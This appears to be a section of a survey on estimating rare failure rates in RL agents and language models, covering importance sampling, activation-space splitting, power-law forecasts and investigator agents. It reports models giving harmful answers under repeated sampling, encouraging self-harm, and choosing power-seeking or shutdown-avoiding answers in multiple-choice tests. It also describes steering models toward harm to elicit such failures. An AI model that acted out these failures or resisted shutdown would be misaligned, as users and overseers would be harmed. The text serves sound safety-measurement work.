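The first two rows are medians over five agents. The last two show how many episodes were needed for an estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The predictor cut the episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 in driving and 3,100 for the humanoid, but it cut those needed to estimate the rate by factors of only 14 and 34. An estimate has to cover all the important kinds of failure, while a search can stop at the first one it finds.

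Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The predictor led to an agent that was more than three times as reliable. They acknowledge that an estimate will often be too low if the predictor underrates some conditions, although predictors trained on weaker agents tend to overrate risk.

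The assumption about weaker agents may be harder to satisfy with language models. A capable model might cause damage through a long plan that earlier versions couldn't have carried out, so those versions' failures would give little warning of it.

### Estimating a failure without finding it

Wu and Hilton compared estimators on language models with one, two or four layers, which were small enough for them to measure the true probabilities by brute force. The inputs were strings of random tokens from eight simple distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was a particular token being the model's top choice for the next token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and distribution and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model only about 65,000 times.

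Two of the estimators used importance sampling, with a proposal of the form

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(s(x)/T)

where s(x) measures how strongly the input favours the target token and T is a temperature. This is the optimum of the KL-penalised DRO adversary, with a score for the rare output in place of the loss. One estimator adjusted the probability of each input token separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, using an algorithm adapted from a search for jailbreaks.

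The other two estimators didn't look for inputs that trigger the event. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), split the model's final internal activations into two parts and paired the first part from each input with the second part from every input. This turned 65,000 real inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and QLD counted how many would produce the target token. It assumes the two parts are independent, which is only approximately true.

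Both importance samplers beat QLD, which beat the bell-curve method. The bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. The sampler that adjusts tokens separately worked best on the smaller models, and the random-walk sampler worked best on the larger ones.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) object to part of this comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. An estimator that finds no triggering input returns zero, and Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite at zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use. Parulekar and Liu used an error measure that stays finite and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

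Their own method, GA-AMLS, adapts a technique called multilevel splitting to the model's activations:

1. Fit a distribution to activations from ordinary inputs and draw a population from it.
2. Score each activation by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice.
3. Discard the lowest-scoring activations and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move the copies around at random, rejecting any move that takes one below the current threshold.
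5. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token is the top choice.

The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. If half survive each time, 20 rounds are enough to estimate a probability of about one in a million, even though no single round depends on an event rarer than one in two.

When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS was the most accurate method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because QLD tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a catastrophe is rare enough to tolerate might reasonably prefer that bias. GA-AMLS estimates were sometimes far too low, especially on strings of hexadecimal characters, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit between their assumed distribution and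 the real activations.

QLD and GA-AMLS can estimate the probability of an event even when finding an example of it is infeasible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

This difference could also matter for training. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower its failure rate, as estimated by importance sampling, amounts to adversarial training, because it involves finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them. Training with an estimator such as QLD might also reduce failures for which no search has found an input. Neither paper tests this, and both study a single output token on random text, a much simpler setting than an agent deleting files.

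### Rare responses to a given prompt

A deployed language model usually samples its responses, so one safe answer doesn't show that a prompt is safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models and compared each model's most predictable response with 10,000 sampled ones.

| Model | Harmful in the single response (%) | Harmful at least once in 10,000 (%) |
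|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

With this many samples, the judge's errors can matter as much as the model's. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one safe response to 63% of the requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

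Sampling 10,000 responses to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with an unsafe version of the same model as the proposal. They made this version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations to shift it towards harmful answers. A stronger shift produces more harmful responses, but they look less like the ones the original model would write, which makes the importance weights vary widely.

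Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the original model. The first mixes the original model's probabilities into each token choice, so the proposal can produce any response that the original can. In the second, the unsafe version writes the opening and the original model writes the rest. The proposal and the original model give each token after the opening the same probability, so those tokens don't affect the weight. Angell and colleagues chose the settings automatically using a tenth of the requests.

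With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm a probability much below one in 10,000, and the comparison excluded requests for which those samples contained no harmful response. The method's lowest estimates, including one of five in a trillion, are therefore untested.

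The method also worked on questions that didn't ask for anything harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it on 20 leading questions for each of two faults, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user instead of being accurate) and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact). On both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was the rarer fault on these questions.

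Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the requests more effective. The probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from five in a trillion to about 1 in 700. So an estimate that is accurate for one prompt may be far off for a rewording of the same request.

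### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked on extending such estimates to untested prompts. They define a prompt's elicitation probability, f(x) in the formula above, as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

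Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one prompt in n has a higher elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by roughly the same factor. They fitted the law to the ten riskiest prompts in a test set and extrapolated it to larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the probability then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again at one prompt in 10,000 and at one in 100,000, it reaches 6.1 and then 4.1. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is exp(−4.1), or about 1.7%, far higher than for any prompt in a test of 1,000.

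In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000.

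The power-law forecasts had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 50, and some missed badly. But a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the power law.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. This measure leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

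Jones and colleagues also tested a risk that doesn't involve a malicious user. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs in areas such as sales and medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The power law predicted the highest probability of a misaligned choice with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it can act.

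All of this assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, only in larger numbers, and that the riskiest prompts in the test follow the same pattern as the riskiest ones in use. If a model misbehaves only after a phrase that appears in one prompt in a billion, a test of 1,000 prompts would show no sign of it, and the forecast would be too low.

Angell and colleagues used a related forecast, in which their estimates for 30% of their reworded requests accurately predicted the worst risks among the other 70%. This test was easier than it may seem because they split the rewordings at random, so most of the requests in the larger group probably had other versions in the smaller one.

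### Investigators that write ordinary-looking prompts

The estimators need either a set of prompts or a way to generate them. Investigator agents are language models trained to write prompts that elicit a chosen behavior. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained theirs to imitate a posterior distribution, the probability of each prompt given that the behavior occurred. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(x) f(x), where p(x) is the prior probability of prompt x and f(x) is the probability that it elicits the behavior. If p were the distribution of users' prompts, the investigator would make a very good proposal for importance sampling. But Li and colleagues wanted fluent prompts, which aren't necessarily the ones users are likely to write.

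In one test, the investigator tried to draw false answers from a Llama model and reached a hallucination rate of 85%. This figure measures how well the search worked. The rate for ordinary users could be far lower, and estimating it would require weighting the prompts by how often people ask such things.

An investigator has trouble learning to elicit very rare behaviors, because it gets no reward if it never succeeds. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of the non-profit research lab Transluce describes the lab's solution, the propensity bound. Transluce samples responses from a second model that shows the behavior more readily, then corrects for how unlikely those responses are under the target model. This gives a lower bound on how strongly a prompt elicits the behavior, and Transluce bases the investigator's reward on it.

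A simplified version shows why it is a lower bound. Let π be the target model and g a second model whose responses to prompt x all show the behavior. Then

log f(x) ≥ E_g[log(π(y|x)/g(y|x))]

because the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average. The right-hand side equals −KL(g‖π), so this is the DRO adversary's penalised objective again, with the same score for every response that shows the behavior.

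Suppose the target gives one harmful response with probability 0.0001 and another with probability 0.0009, so f(x) is 0.001. If the second model, g, writes each half the time, the bound is 0.0006. If g writes only the first, the bound falls to 0.0001. Missing some harmful responses makes the bound looser but still valid, whereas it would make an importance-sampling estimate wrong. The bound also rises whenever a new prompt makes these responses slightly more likely, so the investigator can improve long before the target produces one.

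According to *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's page on its partner organisations, Transluce's investigators used this method to write realistic prompts for open-weight Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, and some of the models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained investigators against gradually less weakened versions of the target, much as Uesato and colleagues learned from weaker agents. This beat the propensity bound when an investigator had one goal, but not when it had several.

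Transluce later published a much larger collection, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open-weight models, each triggered by a single message. The team found these patterns either by evolving prompts towards a behavior, using access to the model's internals, or by generating and testing many prompts. The behaviors range from inventing a name for the user to giving dangerous advice to someone in distress.

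As in red-teaming, the searches exploited gaps in the judge's instructions. For example, an early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review what the searches found, and revised the instructions until the judge's labels consistently matched the reviewers'.

*WeirdChat* then resampled responses to estimate how often each behavior occurs. Some appear in about 1% of responses and others nearly every time. These behaviors aren't rare once a user has written the right kind of prompt. How often users write such prompts is unknown, and estimating it would require a sample of real conversations. Even so, *WeirdChat* is good evidence that a search can find severe failures without relying on disguised harmful requests, which the attackers in the chatbot co-training systems mostly use.

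### Comparison with co-training

| Method | What it needs to know about inputs | Probability it gives | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor (Uesato and colleagues) | A distribution to sample from | The agent's overall failure rate | Measuring, and choosing the most reliable agent |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | The exact probability of each input | Rate over random inputs | Measuring |
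| Splitting in activation space (Parulekar and Liu) | A sample of inputs | Rate over random inputs | Measuring |
| Unsafe proposal model (Angell and colleagues) | One prompt at a time | Rate over responses to that prompt | Measuring |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | A sample of the prompts expected in use | Forecasts for a larger deployment | Measuring, and choosing a red-teaming model |
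| Investigators with the propensity bound | A description of the behavior | A lower bound for each prompt | Finding failures |
| Co-training | A list of seed requests | Only the attacker's success rate | Training safer models |

Only co-training has produced safer models, and it doesn't give the probability of a failure in ordinary use. ASTPrompter comes a little closer by rewarding likely prompts, but it doesn't estimate how often failures occur. Jones and colleagues note that a search can also waste effort on failures too rare ever to come up. Their forecasts helped red-teaming slightly by predicting whether a cheap model or a more expensive one would find the riskier prompt for the same money. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice, and 79% of the time when the two models' results differed by a factor of more than 100.

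In principle, a trained attacker could serve as the proposal distribution in importance sampling. Wu and Hilton say that any red-teaming method can, if one can calculate p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that a user writes prompt x and q(x) is the probability that the method generates it. Calculating p(x) requires a model of what users write. A developer could train a language model on real conversations for this, and Angell and colleagues suggest building a similar model of harmless prompts.

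The denominator of the ratio is the probability that the attacker writes a particular prompt. This is easy to compute for an attacker like Tava's, which writes its prompt directly. It is harder for GPT-Red, which drafts, tests and revises its attacks, because the probability of the final text is a sum over every series of drafts that could have led to it. Private reasoning before the prompt, as in Self-RedTeam, causes the same difficulty.

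Long prompts would also make the weights very uneven, because small differences per token compound, and a single prompt could determine the whole estimate.

Mode collapse would make the estimates worse. An attacker as repetitive as Tava's would resemble the proposal that draws kind A half the time and kind B almost never, so its estimates would usually be too low.

Co-training would add to the error, because the defender learns to resist the attacks this attacker writes. Suppose the defender stops failing on kind A but still fails on kind B. The estimate would fall from 0.00001 to nearly zero, but the true rate would fall only from 0.00005 to 0.00004. To measure how much safer the defender had become, a developer would need a proposal that wasn't used to train it.
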